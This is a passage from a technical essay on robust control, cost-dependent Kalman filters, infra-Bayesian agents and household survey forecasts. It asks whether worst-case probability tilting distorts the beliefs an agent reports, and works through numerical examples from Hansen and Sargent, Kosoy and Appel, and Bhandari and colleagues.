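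Suppose that the probability of hostility is 5%, $\theta$ is 5, and the plan is worth 10 more if the person is friendly than if they are hostile. Tilting multiplies the odds of hostility by $e^{10/5}$, or about 7.4, which raises the probability to 28%. If the gap in value is 20 instead, the multiplier is $e^{4}$, or about 55, and the probability rises to 74%. The agent has the same evidence about the person in both cases, so the difference in probability comes only from the stakes.

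The tilted probability differs between plans, as the worst-case model does under the maxmin rule. The figures below use the payoffs from the original sharing example.

| Plan | Value if friendly | Value if hostile | Tilted probability of hostility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share the task | 10 | −20 | 96% |
| Work alone | 2 | 2 | 5% |
| Buy the insurance | −3 | 7 | 0.7% |

An agent using the maxmin rule had a range of 2% to 40% and could never go outside it. Tilting has no such limit. High enough stakes can bring any probability above zero as close to certainty as one likes. What restrains the agent is the price $\theta$, as the formula behind the tilting shows:

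$$\min_{p}\Big\{\sum_z p(z)V(z)+\theta\sum_z p(z)\ln\frac{p(z)}{q(z)}\Big\}=-\theta\ln\sum_z q(z)\,e^{-V(z)/\theta}$$

The opponent picks the probabilities $p$ that minimize the plan's expected value plus a penalty, which is $\theta$ times the relative entropy, a measure of how far $p$ is from $q$. Suppose a plan is worth 10 with a friendly person and 0 with a hostile one. The reference model gives a 5% chance of hostility, so it values the plan at 9.5. Under the tilted probability of 28%, the plan is worth 7.2, and the penalty adds 1.4, for a score of 8.6. The score therefore falls much less than the jump from 5% to 28% suggests.

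Hansen and Sargent allow separate penalties for doubting the probabilities of the hidden states and for doubting what follows from each state. A designer could make the first penalty infinite, which would leave the chance of hostility at 5%. The agent's caution would then distort its predictions about behaviour, and it would overestimate the harm that friendly people do. If a friendly person accidentally ruins 2% of tasks, and each ruined task carries a loss of 10, tilting with a penalty of 5 raises the agent's estimate of that rate to 13%.

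### Filters that depend on the cost

Control engineers had arrived at something similar two decades earlier, using a model without an opponent. In their approach, called risk-sensitive control, the controller minimizes the average of the exponential of its cost, so one large loss counts for much more than several small ones. Whittle (1981), in *Risk-sensitive linear/quadratic/gaussian control*, found that modified forms of certainty equivalence and the separation principle still hold, with a version of the Kalman filter producing the estimate. Bensoussan and van Schuppen (1983) solved a general continuous-time version in *Optimal control of partially observable stochastic systems with an exponential-of-integral performance index*. Their filter has the same structure as Kalman's, but the cost appears in it explicitly.

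For a single hidden quantity, the filter keeps an estimate $r$ and a measure of spread $P$, which changes according to

$$\frac{dP}{dt}=2FP+G^2-P^2\Big(\frac{H^2}{R}-\mu Q\Big).$$

$F$ describes how the quantity moves by itself, $G$ is the size of the random disturbances, and $H^2/R$ measures how informative the sensor is. $Q$ is the penalty for being away from the target, and $\mu$ sets how risk-averse the controller is. Without the term $\mu Q$, this would be the Kalman filter's equation. That term makes the controller behave as if its sensor were less informative than it is, and a further term, $\mu PQr$, pushes the estimate away from the target.

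Suppose the quantity tends to return to a target of zero ($F=-1$), $G$, $H$ and $R$ are all 1, and the sensor has been reading 1 for a long time while the controller does nothing. The Kalman filter's estimate settles at 0.29. With the same readings and $\mu Q$ at 0.375, the cost-dependent filter's estimate settles at 0.34, and doubling the cost raises it to 0.42.

The exponential of a total cost is the exponential of past cost times the exponential of future cost, so another loss raises it more when past losses are large. A controller that can't see the state can't be sure how large its past losses are. It has to prepare more carefully for the states in which it has already lost a lot, and the filter does this by giving those states extra weight. If the controller can see all its past losses, the extra weight is the same for every hidden state and cancels out. Accordingly, Bensoussan and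 van Schuppen recover the ordinary Kalman filter when $Q$ is zero, and come close to it when $\mu$ is small.

Bensoussan and van Schuppen conclude that separation doesn't hold in general, while Whittle says that a modified version does. The two results are compatible because the controller still estimates first and acts second, but the estimator has to take the costs into account. Bensoussan and van Schuppen also point out that the function their filter computes is not, in general, the probability density of the state given the readings. Showing an operator $r$ as the "estimated position" would therefore be misleading.

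Some risk-sensitive problems avoid this. Lleo and Runggaldier, in *On the separation of estimation and control in risk-sensitive investment problems*, study an investor who can't observe some of the factors that drive asset prices. They prove that, for a broad class of such problems, the investor can work with the ordinary probabilities of those factors and apply its risk aversion only when choosing trades. The investor's trades don't affect what it observes, and it can see what its portfolio has earned, so presumably there are no hidden past losses to allow for.

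A distorted estimate doesn't have to lean towards bad outcomes. The opponent in Taşkesen and colleagues' work can change the distribution of the noise but can't react to the hidden state. They prove that its best strategy is to leave the average of the noise at zero and increase the spread, because the controller could anticipate and cancel any steady push. The controller then runs an ordinary Kalman filter that assumes more noise. Fochesato, Falconi and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust LQG with Kullback-Leibler Ambiguity Sets*, limit the opponent by relative entropy separately at each time step. They also find that the worst noise is still normally distributed, though they assume from the start that its average is zero.

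Such a filter can err in either direction. If it predicts 0, the sensor reads 1, and the two are equally reliable, the estimate is 0.5. Tripling the assumed variance of the sensor noise lowers the estimate to 0.25, while tripling the variance of the prediction raises it to 0.75. In each case the agent trusts one source too little, but it doesn't systematically expect the worst. The jump from 5% to 28% requires an opponent that can treat friendly and hostile people differently.

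### Carry-over from one round to the next

So far the agent has tilted its probabilities once. An agent that deals with the same person repeatedly has to decide whether to store the tilted or the untilted probability. Storing the tilted one leads to carry-over, because the next tilt is applied on top of it. With a gap of 10 and no evidence, three tilts raise the probability of hostility from 5% to 28%, then 74%, then 96%.

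In Hansen and Sargent's version without commitment, the agent keeps the ordinary posterior $q$, which it updates by Bayes' rule in the reference model, even though it distrusts that model. Each period it tilts $q$ toward the worst case, chooses an action and discards the tilted version, so the tilt does not carry over into its later beliefs. Hansen and Sargent chose this design partly for convenience, since the agent then has to solve only one estimation problem rather than one for every model it worries about. The design also keeps an untilted forecast available, which is accurate to the extent that the reference model is.

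The difference grows when evidence arrives. Suppose that the person keeps one promise between rounds and that friendly people keep promises three times as often as hostile ones.

| Round | Carried over, no evidence | Posterior, one promise between rounds | Tilted afresh, one promise between rounds | Carried over, one promise between rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 5% | 28% | 28% |
| 2 | 74% | 1.7% | 11% | 49% |
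| 3 | 96% | 0.6% | 4% | 70% |

Each kept promise divides the odds of hostility by three, and each round of tilting multiplies them by 7.4. If the tilt carries over from one round to the next, the person would need to keep at least two promises per round to stop the agent's suspicion from growing. An agent that tilts afresh each round remains more wary than the evidence warrants, but it becomes less wary as the person keeps more promises.

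### Fears that contradict each other

A drawback of tilting afresh is that worst-case beliefs about the hidden state are generally inconsistent over time, as Hansen and Sargent found. An ordinary Bayesian gets tomorrow's belief by updating today's belief on tomorrow's evidence, but tomorrow's worst-case belief is generally not today's worst-case belief updated in this way.

Suppose the agent values a payoff one period away at 0.9 of its present worth, and that the person's character will change the payoff by 10 tomorrow and not at all today. Today that gap is worth 9, so the tilted probability of hostility is 24%. Tomorrow it is worth 10, and the tilted probability rises to 28%. The agent has learned nothing overnight, but its belief is more distorted because the danger is closer and therefore less discounted.

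Hansen and Sargent attribute the conflict to the fact that choosing an action means looking forward, while estimating the hidden state means looking back over the record. Each period has its own imaginary opponent, who minimizes the value from that date on and isn't bound by the previous opponent's choice. The conflict disappears if the agent doesn't discount the future and the hidden state has no direct effect on its payoffs. When the conflict remains, it concerns only the hidden state. The agent's distorted probabilities for what it will observe can still form one consistent distribution, and since an agent can act only on what it observes, its decisions stay consistent too.

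The inconsistency is probably harmless if the agent discards the tilted figure after each choice. But it would confuse a user who saw the figures, because the agent would report 24% on Monday and 28% on Tuesday with no evidence to explain the change. A designer could test whether something other than evidence is changing an agent's reported probability by checking whether it moves in a predictable direction when no new information arrives.

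### When the opponent commits in advance

Hansen and Sargent (2010), in *Robust Estimation and Control under Commitment*, give the opponent a single move. It chooses one worst-case model at the start and has to keep to it. The worst-case beliefs are then consistent by construction, but the agent can no longer use the ordinary posterior as its summary of the past. If $q_{j}^{-}$ is the belief after the usual Bayesian update in period $j$, the agent stores

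$$\tilde q_j(z)\propto q_j^{-}(z)\,e^{-\beta^{j}U_j(z)/\theta}$$

and begins the next update from there. $U_j(z)$ is the payoff in that period if the hidden state is $z$, and $\beta$ is the discount factor. This is carry-over, although each step tilts by one period's payoff and not by the value of the whole future. When the agent comes to act, it tilts once more for the future.

In the linear problem, this produces the same kind of filter the engineers found. Suppose the ordinary filter puts the state at 2 with a variance of 1, the cost is half the square of the state, $\theta$ is 5 and there is no discounting. After tilting, the estimate is 2.5 and the variance is 1.25. As $\theta$ falls towards 1, the variance grows without limit. At or below 1, no worst case exists, because the opponent can make things look as bad as it likes. Designers must therefore keep $\theta$ above some minimum,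 which rises with the stakes.

Hansen and Sargent identify an exception. If the hidden state doesn't directly enter the payoff in each period, the stored belief is the ordinary posterior. A hostile person whose sabotage stays hidden would cause carry-over, but one who spoils work in plain sight would not, because the agent knows what it has lost.

Discounting also limits how much the agent's beliefs are distorted. Payoffs shrink with $\beta^j$ while the opponent's penalty doesn't, so the opponent tilts the agent's belief less as time passes. With $\beta$ at 0.9, a payoff gap of 10 that raises a 5% belief to 28% at the start would raise it only to 6% twenty periods later. But the early distortions stay in the stored belief. If hidden sabotage would lower the payoff by 10 every period, then without evidence the belief still rises to 28%, 70% and 92% in the first three rounds. In total, the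 tilting can multiply the odds by at most $e^{20}$, and nineteen kept promises outweigh that. Without discounting, the total tilting would have no limit.

This carry-over is correct for an agent following a plan it made at the start, because the plan requires it to keep giving extra weight to states in which it may already have incurred losses. However, treating the stored belief as a summary of the evidence would be a mistake.

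### A belief or a way of computing

There is a good case against calling any of this a leak. David Jacobson showed in 1973 that the exponential criterion and the game against an opponent are closely related, and Hansen and Sargent use that link to reinterpret the robust agent's decisions. An agent that fully trusts its model, but is risk-sensitive to the right degree, follows exactly the same decision rule. QuantEcon's *Certainty Equivalence and Model Uncertainty* gives the conversion $\theta=-1/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the risk-sensitivity parameter and is negative for a cautious agent.

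The plan that scored 8.6 shows how the two interpretations meet. The robust agent reaches 8.6 by raising the probability of hostility to 28%, averaging, and adding the opponent's payment. The risk-sensitive agent leaves the probability at 5% and computes

$$-5\ln\big(0.95\,e^{-10/5}+0.05\,e^{0}\big)\approx 8.6.$$

It never uses the figure of 28%. Both agents give any particular plan the same score, so nobody could tell them apart by their choices. On this view, the tilted probability is an intermediate result and is no more the agent's belief than any other intermediate number in the calculation. The engineering literature gives this view some support. *Filtering problems with exponential criteria for general Gaussian signals* (2009) remarks that earlier work had introduced the filter's "information state" without giving it any clear probabilistic meaning.

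The reply works for an agent whose tilted probabilities affect only its choice of action. In that case they express a preference, which can't be false in the way a forecast can. Someone could object that the agent is too timid, but not that it has misjudged anyone.

The equivalence covers only choices, so it fails when the number is used for anything else. For example, it doesn't justify the agent telling a user 28% when the risk-sensitive agent would have said 5%. Because choices alone can't show which kind of agent a person resembles, some economists have used surveys to ask people for their forecasts.

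Passing the number to another program causes trouble even if no person sees it. Suppose one program estimates whether people are hostile and another, also robust, decides whom to admit to a project. If the first sends 28% and the second tilts it again for a gap of 10, the second acts on 74%. No risk-sensitive agent with the same $\theta$ and a 5% belief would make the same choices as this pair, so the second interpretation no longer fits their behaviour.

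Under commitment, the agent's stored belief can go wrong in a similar way when the task changes. The belief puts extra weight on hostility to account for losses the agent may have suffered under the old task's payoffs. If the designers give the agent new goals but keep its memory, it will still be suspicious of the same people, for reasons that no longer apply.

An engineer can sometimes reverse the tilting. Dividing the odds behind the 28% by 7.4 gives back 5%, but only if the system has recorded the gap and $\theta$. After many rounds of carry-over, it would need that record for every round. Keeping the ordinary posterior from the beginning is simpler, and the version without commitment has to store it anyway. A controller with a cost-dependent filter would need to run a Kalman filter alongside it, which adds little work because the two filters have the same structure.

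## Infra-Bayesian agents and the imagined adversary

A robust controller starts from a reference model and allows for errors in it. In 2020, Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel began publishing infra-Bayesian theory, which is for agents whose world is too complex for them to write down such a model. Their agent plans against an imagined adversary called Murphy, who decides everything that the agent's hypotheses leave open. The agent's rule for updating on what it sees depends on its payoffs, including payoffs in situations that never arose.

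### A world too complex to describe

A Bayesian agent learns by shifting probability between hypotheses, and the usual guarantees assume that one of them is true. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy questions this assumption because the real world is more complex than any model an agent could compute, and because it contains the agent itself and others who may be trying to predict the agent.

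Gelb's *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025) shows how badly a Bayesian agent can do when the assumption fails. The agent watches a sequence of one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, with each run twice as long as the last. It believes the flips come from a coin with a fixed but unknown bias, and its forecasts never settle. After seven flips it has seen five heads, so it puts the chance of heads at 67%, but the next eight flips are all tails. After those, it puts the chance of heads at 35%, but the next sixteen flips are all heads.

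An infra-Bayesian hypothesis describes only part of the world. In Kosoy's example, the agent watches an endless sequence of zeros and ones, and one hypothesis is that every second digit is zero. This hypothesis does not constrain the other digits, which could follow a pattern that no computer can produce. Mathematically, it is a credal set containing every probability distribution in which every second digit is zero. Murphy picks the distribution in that set under which the agent's plan does worst.

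The agent still has a prior over its hypotheses, so it chooses the policy $\pi$ that achieves

$$\max_{\pi}\sum_i w_i\min_{p\in C_i}\mathbb{E}_p[u(\pi)]$$

where $w_i$ is the weight on hypothesis $i$ and $C_i$ is its credal set. Suppose the agent from the sharing example gives 90% of the weight to the hypothesis that the person's chance of being hostile is at most 10%, and the remaining 10% to a hypothesis that allows any chance at all. Sharing is worth 7 at worst under the first hypothesis and −20 under the second, for an average of 4.3. Working alone is worth 2, so the agent shares. It would work alone only if the second hypothesis had more than about 18.5% of the weight.

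Averaging also lets the agent ignore a Murphy with unlimited power. If the agent adds a hypothesis in which it loses everything whatever it does, every plan's score falls towards the same figure and the plans keep their order. A hypothesis in which only sharing leads to disaster would still affect its choice.

### Two readings of Murphy

In some popular explanations of the theory, the agent assumes that a malevolent deity runs the world and can read its mind. Kosoy's own descriptions sometimes come close to this. On AXRP, Kosoy calls the theory "sort of pessimistic" and says the agent imagines itself playing a zero-sum game. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy 2024) treats maximizing the worst expected payoff over a credal set as equivalent to playing against an opponent who picks a distribution from that set in every round.

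On the other reading, Murphy is a device for proving guarantees. In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy says only that the rule works "as if" an adversary were choosing. If the person's chance of being hostile is at most 10%, sharing is worth at least 7 on average, whether the true figure is 10% or zero, and the agent doesn't have to believe either figure. Defenders add that the theory assumes the worst only about what the agent cannot know, since the agent can learn any regularity that one of its hypotheses describes.

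Work on learning algorithms favours the second reading. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) studies an agent that repeatedly picks one of several options and sees the result. Kosoy and Pathak compare its total reward with the reward guaranteed to a player who knew the true hypothesis but not what the adversary would do. For one class of these problems, they give an algorithm that runs in reasonable time and whose average shortfall per round shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds. They also show that several slightly more general classes are NP-hard, so a fast algorithm for those is unlikely.

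A simpler version of the algorithm first tries the options it has no information about and uses the results to form a narrow guess about what the adversary can do. It then picks the option with the best worst case within that guess, and widens the guess only when results fall outside it. If the adversary could do something but never does, the learner never finds out, and this doesn't hurt its results. An agent like this would share with a stranger early on and become wary only after bad results. This avoids the problem of missing evidence, but it suits only situations where the agent can tolerate some bad rounds.

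Gelb's betting example shows where the pessimism applies. A powerful predictor called Omega has two yes-or-no questions, and each answer is equally likely to be yes or no. Omega asks one of them, and a player may bet on the answer, winning $1.10 if right and losing $1 if wrong. A Bayesian who thinks the answers don't depend on the choice of question will bet. But Omega asks a question the Bayesian will get wrong whenever there is one. The Bayesian therefore wins only when right about both questions, which happens a quarter of the time, and loses an average of 47.5 cents a round.

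An infra-Bayesian player refuses the bet because its credal set includes every way that Omega might choose the question. If Omega were choosing at random, refusing would cost the player 5 cents a round. The player still gives each answer a probability of one half, and is uncertain only about how Omega chooses. If asked whether Omega is trying to cheat, it could honestly say that it doesn't know. On the malevolent reading, it would say yes, which would be false if Omega were harmless.

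### Murphy and what people want

In value learning, an AI system works out what people want while acting on their behalf. In an online exchange, a critic asked whether infra-Bayesian theory suits value learning. People's preferences would be part of the unknown environment, so Murphy, the imagined adversary, would choose the least favourable preferences that a hypothesis allowed. The critic wondered whether such an agent would have any reason to learn more about them.

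The critic also thought that imagining Murphy was too pessimistic compared with how most people think. Someone who doesn't understand part of a situation expects to do worse than an expert, but still expects some good luck along with the bad. Disorder sometimes even helps. For example, random decay would improve a minefield left over from a war, because a minefield is worse than bare wasteland.

One respondent thought the theory useful for showing what is possible when the true world isn't among an agent's hypotheses, but conceded that it has plenty of room for improvement as a guide to practice. Agents with different decision rules need different utility functions to reach the same good policy, so the function that makes an infra-Bayesian agent behave well may look strange to the people whose values it should reflect. This is a problem for any method that relies on people to check what the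 system has learned about their values.

Another critic had objected elsewhere that nobody plans around the possibility of having a stroke in the next few seconds. A defender replied that one of the agent's hypotheses can cap the chance of a stroke, and that the agent would learn this hypothesis and plan accordingly. This reply also partly answers the complaint that Murphy is too strong, because an expectation of mixed luck can be a hypothesis that limits Murphy.

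Whether learning about people is worthwhile depends on what Murphy controls. Suppose a person wants either tea or coffee, and serving the right drink scores 1 and the wrong one 0. Tossing a coin guarantees an average of 0.5. Asking lowers the score by 0.1, so if people answer truthfully under the agent's hypothesis, asking guarantees 0.9. If the hypothesis also lets Murphy choose the person's answer, asking and then tossing a coin guarantees only 0.4, so the agent won't ask. The critic's worry is justified only for agents whose hypotheses allow people's answers to be uninformative.

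### An update that depends on what didn't happen

If an agent updates its credal set by applying Bayes' rule to each distribution separately, the maxmin rule can then select an action that contradicts the plan it selected before. Kosoy explains on AXRP that this is why infra-Bayesianism doesn't update this way.

Kosoy and Appel therefore replaced each distribution with a richer object. An affine measure is a pair $(\lambda\mu,b)$, where $\mu$ is a probability distribution, $\lambda$ is a scale factor and $b$ is a fixed amount of value. It gives a payoff function $f$ the score $\lambda\mathbb{E}_\mu[f]+b$, and the agent takes the lowest score in its set. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, write the first step of the update as

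$$(\lambda\mu,\,b)\;\mapsto\;\big(\lambda\mu L,\;\;b+\lambda\,\mu((1-L)g)\big).$$

Here $L$ equals 1 in every history that fits the observation and 0 in all others. The first entry drops the histories that the observation excludes. The second adds the value the agent would have expected from them, according to a payoff function $g$. The agent then rescales the whole set so that a payoff of 0 everywhere scores 0 and a payoff of 1 everywhere scores 1.

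For an agent that starts with an ordinary credal set $C$, the two steps combine into one formula for the worst-case expectation of $f$ after the observation:

$$\frac{\min_{p\in C}\mathbb{E}_p[Lf+(1-L)g]-\min_{p\in C}\mathbb{E}_p[(1-L)g]}{\min_{p\in C}\mathbb{E}_p[L+(1-L)g]-\min_{p\in C}\mathbb{E}_p[(1-L)g]}$$

If $C$ contains a single distribution, $g$ cancels out and the formula reduces to Bayes' rule, but if $C$ contains two or more, $g$ can change the result.

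Suppose the agent has written to someone for help, and its one hypothesis allows two models. Both give a 50% chance of a reply. If the person replies, they help with probability 90% under model A and 50% under model B. Without a reply, the agent would have to use software that works 20% of the time under A and 80% under B. Working software is worth 1 and broken software 0, so the branch without a reply is worth 0.2 under A and 0.8 under B.

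The person replies. To find the worst-case expectation that they help, set $f$ to 1 if they help and 0 if they don't.

| Quantity | Model A | Model B | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping counts as 1, plus the other branch | 0.45 + 0.10 = 0.55 | 0.25 + 0.40 = 0.65 | 0.55 |
| The other branch alone | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Any result after a reply counts as 1, plus the other branch | 0.50 + 0.10 = 0.60 | 0.50 + 0.40 = 0.90 | 0.60 |

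The result is (0.55 − 0.10)/(0.60 − 0.10), or 0.9. Suppose instead that, if the person hadn't replied, the agent would have received 0.5 whether or not the software worked. The three minimums become 0.50, 0.25 and 0.75, and the result is 0.5. The result changes with this payoff even though the agent has the same models and the same reply from the same person in both cases.

The same formula gives a worst-case expectation that the person doesn't help, and the two figures together show what the updated set implies.

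| Value of the other branch under A and B | Worst case for "helps" | Worst case for "doesn't help" | Implied chance of help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 50% to 90% |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |

The evidence supports the range from 50% to 90% in every row. In the first and last rows the range has shrunk to a single number, although the agent has learned nothing that would narrow it.

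This happens because Murphy has to choose one model for the whole history. In the first row, model B has a less helpful person but also gives the agent good software in the other branch, and the software helps the agent more than the less helpful person hurts it. Model A is therefore the worst case overall, even though its person is more helpful. An agent that took its forecast from the updated set could be too trusting or too suspicious, depending on events that never took place.

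The weights on whole hypotheses can change in the same way, because the denominator of the formula serves as a hypothesis's probability for the observation. Suppose the chance of a reply is exactly 50% under one hypothesis and anything from 20% to 80% under another, and the agent gives them equal weight. After a reply, the vaguer hypothesis has 29% of the weight if the no-reply branch would have been worth 0, and 62% if it would have been worth 1.

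### Keeping to the plan

Economists had found the same dependence earlier. *A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* describes the standard way to compare two bets after an event, which is to give both bets the same payoff in case the event doesn't happen. Under the sure-thing principle, the choice of that payoff doesn't affect the comparison. A maxmin agent can violate this principle, so which bet it prefers can depend on the payoff chosen.

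*Updating preferences with multiple priors* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2007) demonstrates this with one of Ellsberg's urns. It holds 120 balls, of which 40 are black and the rest are red or yellow. In the paper's numerical example, the player thinks between 30 and 50 balls are red. A bet on black wins with a probability of 33%, and a bet on red with a probability of at least 25%, so a maxmin player bets on black. If a yellow ball also wins under both bets, the bet on black wins with a probability of at least 58% and the bet on red with a probability of 67%, so the player bets on red.

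The player might instead choose after hearing that the ball isn't yellow. If the player applies Bayes' rule to each distribution, the lowest probability is 44% for black and 43% for red. The player therefore bets on black in both games, although the best plan for the second game was red. *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1993) studies a maximum-likelihood rule, under which the player keeps only the distributions that made the observation most probable. That leaves only the distribution with 50 red balls, so the player bets on red in both games and abandons the plan for the first.

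The infra-Bayesian formula preserves both plans. It gives black 57% and red 43% if yellow would have paid nothing, and black 44% and red 56% if yellow would have paid 1. Hanany and Klibanoff's solution applies Bayes' rule to only some of the distributions and lets the choice of distributions depend on the bets available. They add a third option to each game and show that no single updated set of probabilities then preserves both plans. Within their framework, a maxmin player that wants to keep to its plans must let its updated probabilities depend on the decision it faces.

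The stakes can be much higher than in an urn problem, as in counterfactual mugging, where a predictor called Omega flips a fair coin. On heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. On tails, it pays the agent $1 million, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. Before the flip, being willing to pay is worth $499,950 on average. An agent that forgets the tails branch after seeing heads keeps its $100, whereas the infra-Bayesian update retains that branch's value, so an infra-Bayesian agent pays as planned.

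### Whether to call it a belief

The updated set changes with the agent's payoffs even when the evidence stays the same, so it isn't a belief in the sense of a forecast. Kosoy says on AXRP that the update depends on the agent's utility function and on what the agent would have done had the observed event not happened. It would be clearer to call the set a summary of what the agent has learned and what it stood to gain if the event had not happened. Cost-dependent filters in control engineering similarly account for losses that the controller may already have incurred.

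An agent that wants to follow its original plan needs this information, just as an investor needs to know what else is in a portfolio before buying another share, so this isn't a fault in the decision rule. A leak occurs only if somebody mistakes the resulting number for the probability that a person will help.

The update puts the payoffs in the offset $b$ and keeps them separate from each model's probabilities for the remaining histories. If the program rescales each model's probabilities to sum to one, it recovers 90% from model A and 50% from model B, regardless of what the software would have been worth. The agent can then report the range from 50% to 90%.

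A program that discards measures to save memory could lose this range. Aryal and colleagues point out that an agent can discard any measure that never determines the minimum. After the update in the first row of the table, model B's offset is 0.6 higher than model A's, while their expectations for any payoff between 0 and 1 differ by at most 0.4. Model B therefore never determines the minimum, and a program that discarded it would keep only the 90%. The program could avoid this by storing the original credal set and a record of the observations. Kosoy notes that the agent could also choose its entire policy in advance. It would then need no updated set to decide what to do.

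### A working agent for small problems

Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first proof-of-concept infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner. It handles problems with a finite number of outcomes and no changing state, such as a choice between two slot machines. They first gave it a single affine measure, so Murphy had nothing to choose. It behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent with the same hypotheses in all four environments they tested under this setup.

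In the next task, the first machine paid out with a probability between 30% and 70%, and the second between 40% and 80%. An unknown process could choose new probabilities at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always played the second machine, which guaranteed it an average of at least 0.4. Bayesian agents that were certain of the wrong pair of probabilities could average 0.3. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also have picked the second machine, so the result is evidence against particular priors, not against Bayesian agents in general.

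The agent doesn't learn in this task, even if the first machine keeps paying more, because under its hypothesis past payouts reveal nothing about the next one. An agent with the same kind of hypothesis about a colleague would still give them a 30% to 70% chance of being helpful after a hundred helpful days. Its fear would persist because it ignored the evidence, not because it had too little. A designer could prevent this by adding a hypothesis that people behave consistently, which could gain weight as the helpful days added up.

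Another test was Newcomb's problem, in which a transparent box holds $1 and a closed box holds $10 if a predictor expects the agent to take only the closed box. Taking only the closed box is better than taking both if the predictor is right more than 55% of the time, and the agent chose correctly at every level of accuracy. The agent knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so it had nothing to learn.

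Kosoy and Appel's original treatment of such problems used a deliberately false prediction. Their agent supposes that it would receive infinite utility if it proved the predictor wrong. Murphy then never chooses a wrong prediction, so the agent plans as if the predictor will be right. Since a perfect predictor never errs, no observation contradicts the supposition. But if someone asked the agent what would happen if it fooled the predictor, its answer, infinite utility, would be absurd. Kosoy and Appel later replaced the infinite utility with an empty set of outcomes, which marks a wrong prediction as impossible.

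The most informative test had two machines that paid out 30% and 70% of the time. In a risky world, but not in a safe one, the better machine also carried a small chance of a 1,000-point loss. The infra-Bayesian agent assigned ordinary probabilities to which machine was better, but not to whether the world was risky. The table compares it with Bayesian agents that always chose the machine with the higher expected reward. Regret is the expected reward lost relative to a player who knew the true world.

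| Risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expected 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expected 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian that expected 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

When most worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian with the right prior and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. Thompson sampling barely helped the Bayesian with the wrong prior, whose median regret was still 595.2. When most worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was about a hundred times that of the Bayesian. In a safe world, each play of the worse machine adds an average of 0.4 to regret, so the agent's regret of 39.6 corresponds to 99 such plays, meaning it avoided a harmless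 machine almost the whole time.

Within each type of world, this agent could use its record of plays and payouts to give an ordinary probability for which machine pays out more often. It has no probability that the better machine is a trap, because it combines the safe and risky worlds without weights. If an interface based its output on whichever type of world gave the lowest score, it would label the machine a trap, and in the mostly safe setting that label would be wrong about 99% of the time.

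A designer who wanted a forecast could give the agent an ordinary prior over safe and risky worlds, updated by Bayes' rule and used only to answer questions. If that prior were badly wrong, users would get a bad forecast, but the agent wouldn't play the trapped machine because of it.

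## Whether people report worst-case forecasts in economic surveys

Designers can look inside an artificial agent to see which of its numbers produced an answer, but nobody can do that with a person. Economists can instead use decades of surveys on what people expect to happen to prices, jobs and the stock market, and compare the answers with better forecasts or with what happened later. If people answer from a worst-case model, their errors should lean towards the outcomes they fear.

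People's financial choices can't show whether worst-case evaluation affects their predictions, because a robust agent and a risk-sensitive one can make identical choices. QuantEcon's *Survey Data and Subjective Beliefs in Business Cycle Models* describes the same difficulty for a whole economy. When households grow wary of stocks, the fall in prices looks the same whether they have come to expect a crash or have only become less willing to risk one. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by asking people for forecasts. People who have only become more averse to risk should still forecast accurately, while those who have come to expect a crash will forecast low returns.

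A gloomy error doesn't prove that there is a leak, however, because people can also be wrong simply from knowing little about the economy.

### What households expect

Each month, the University of Michigan asks roughly 500 American households what they expect over the next year. *Survey Data and Subjective Beliefs in Business Cycle Models* (Bhandari, Borovička and Ho, 2025) compares the answers from 1982 to 2019 with forecasts from a statistical model. The model predicts each of nine economic series, including inflation, unemployment and interest rates, from the values of all nine in the latest two quarters.

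Households give their inflation forecasts as numbers, but for unemployment they only choose between "more", "less" and "about the same". Bhandari and colleagues turn these answers into an average forecast by assuming that households' forecasts follow a normal distribution, and that people answer "about the same" when they expect a change smaller than some threshold. QuantEcon reproduces their figures with a threshold of about one percentage point. With that threshold, if 35% of households answer "more" and 15% answer "less", the average forecast is a rise of about 0.48 points. Halving the threshold would halve that figure, so the size of the unemployment error depends partly on the threshold chosen.

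On average, households' forecasts were higher than the benchmark by 0.52 percentage points for unemployment and 1.22 for inflation. Both errors grew in every recession of the period. They also tended to rise and fall together. A single factor explains about four-fifths of their joint variation, but with only two series it would explain at least half even if the errors were unrelated. If the two errors varied by equal amounts, four-fifths would correspond to a correlation of 0.6.

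Bhandari and colleagues interpret the errors as pessimism. In their model, households tilt their probabilities towards futures they value less, using the same formula as a robust controller. Suppose the evidence supports a 20% chance of a bad year, in which unemployment would be 3 percentage points higher and inflation 4 points higher than in a good year. If the tilt raises that chance to 40%, the household's forecasts rise by 0.6 points for unemployment and 0.8 for inflation. If it raises the chance to 50% instead, the forecasts rise by 0.9 and 1.2 points. A change in pessimism therefore moves both errors together, which seems necessary to match the survey data. The tilt can also reverse and make households optimistic. With the parameter values that Bhandari and colleagues chose to match the survey, this would happen in roughly 18% of quarters.

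Their interpretation works only if households think of high inflation as bad. If people associated recessions with low inflation, tilting towards recessions would lower their inflation forecasts. *Survey data and subjective beliefs in business cycle models* (Bhandari, Borovička and Ho, 2019), an earlier version of the paper, cites a Bank of England survey in support of this assumption. Between 1999 and 2017, the share of British households who thought that faster price rises would weaken the economy ranged from 50% to 80%.

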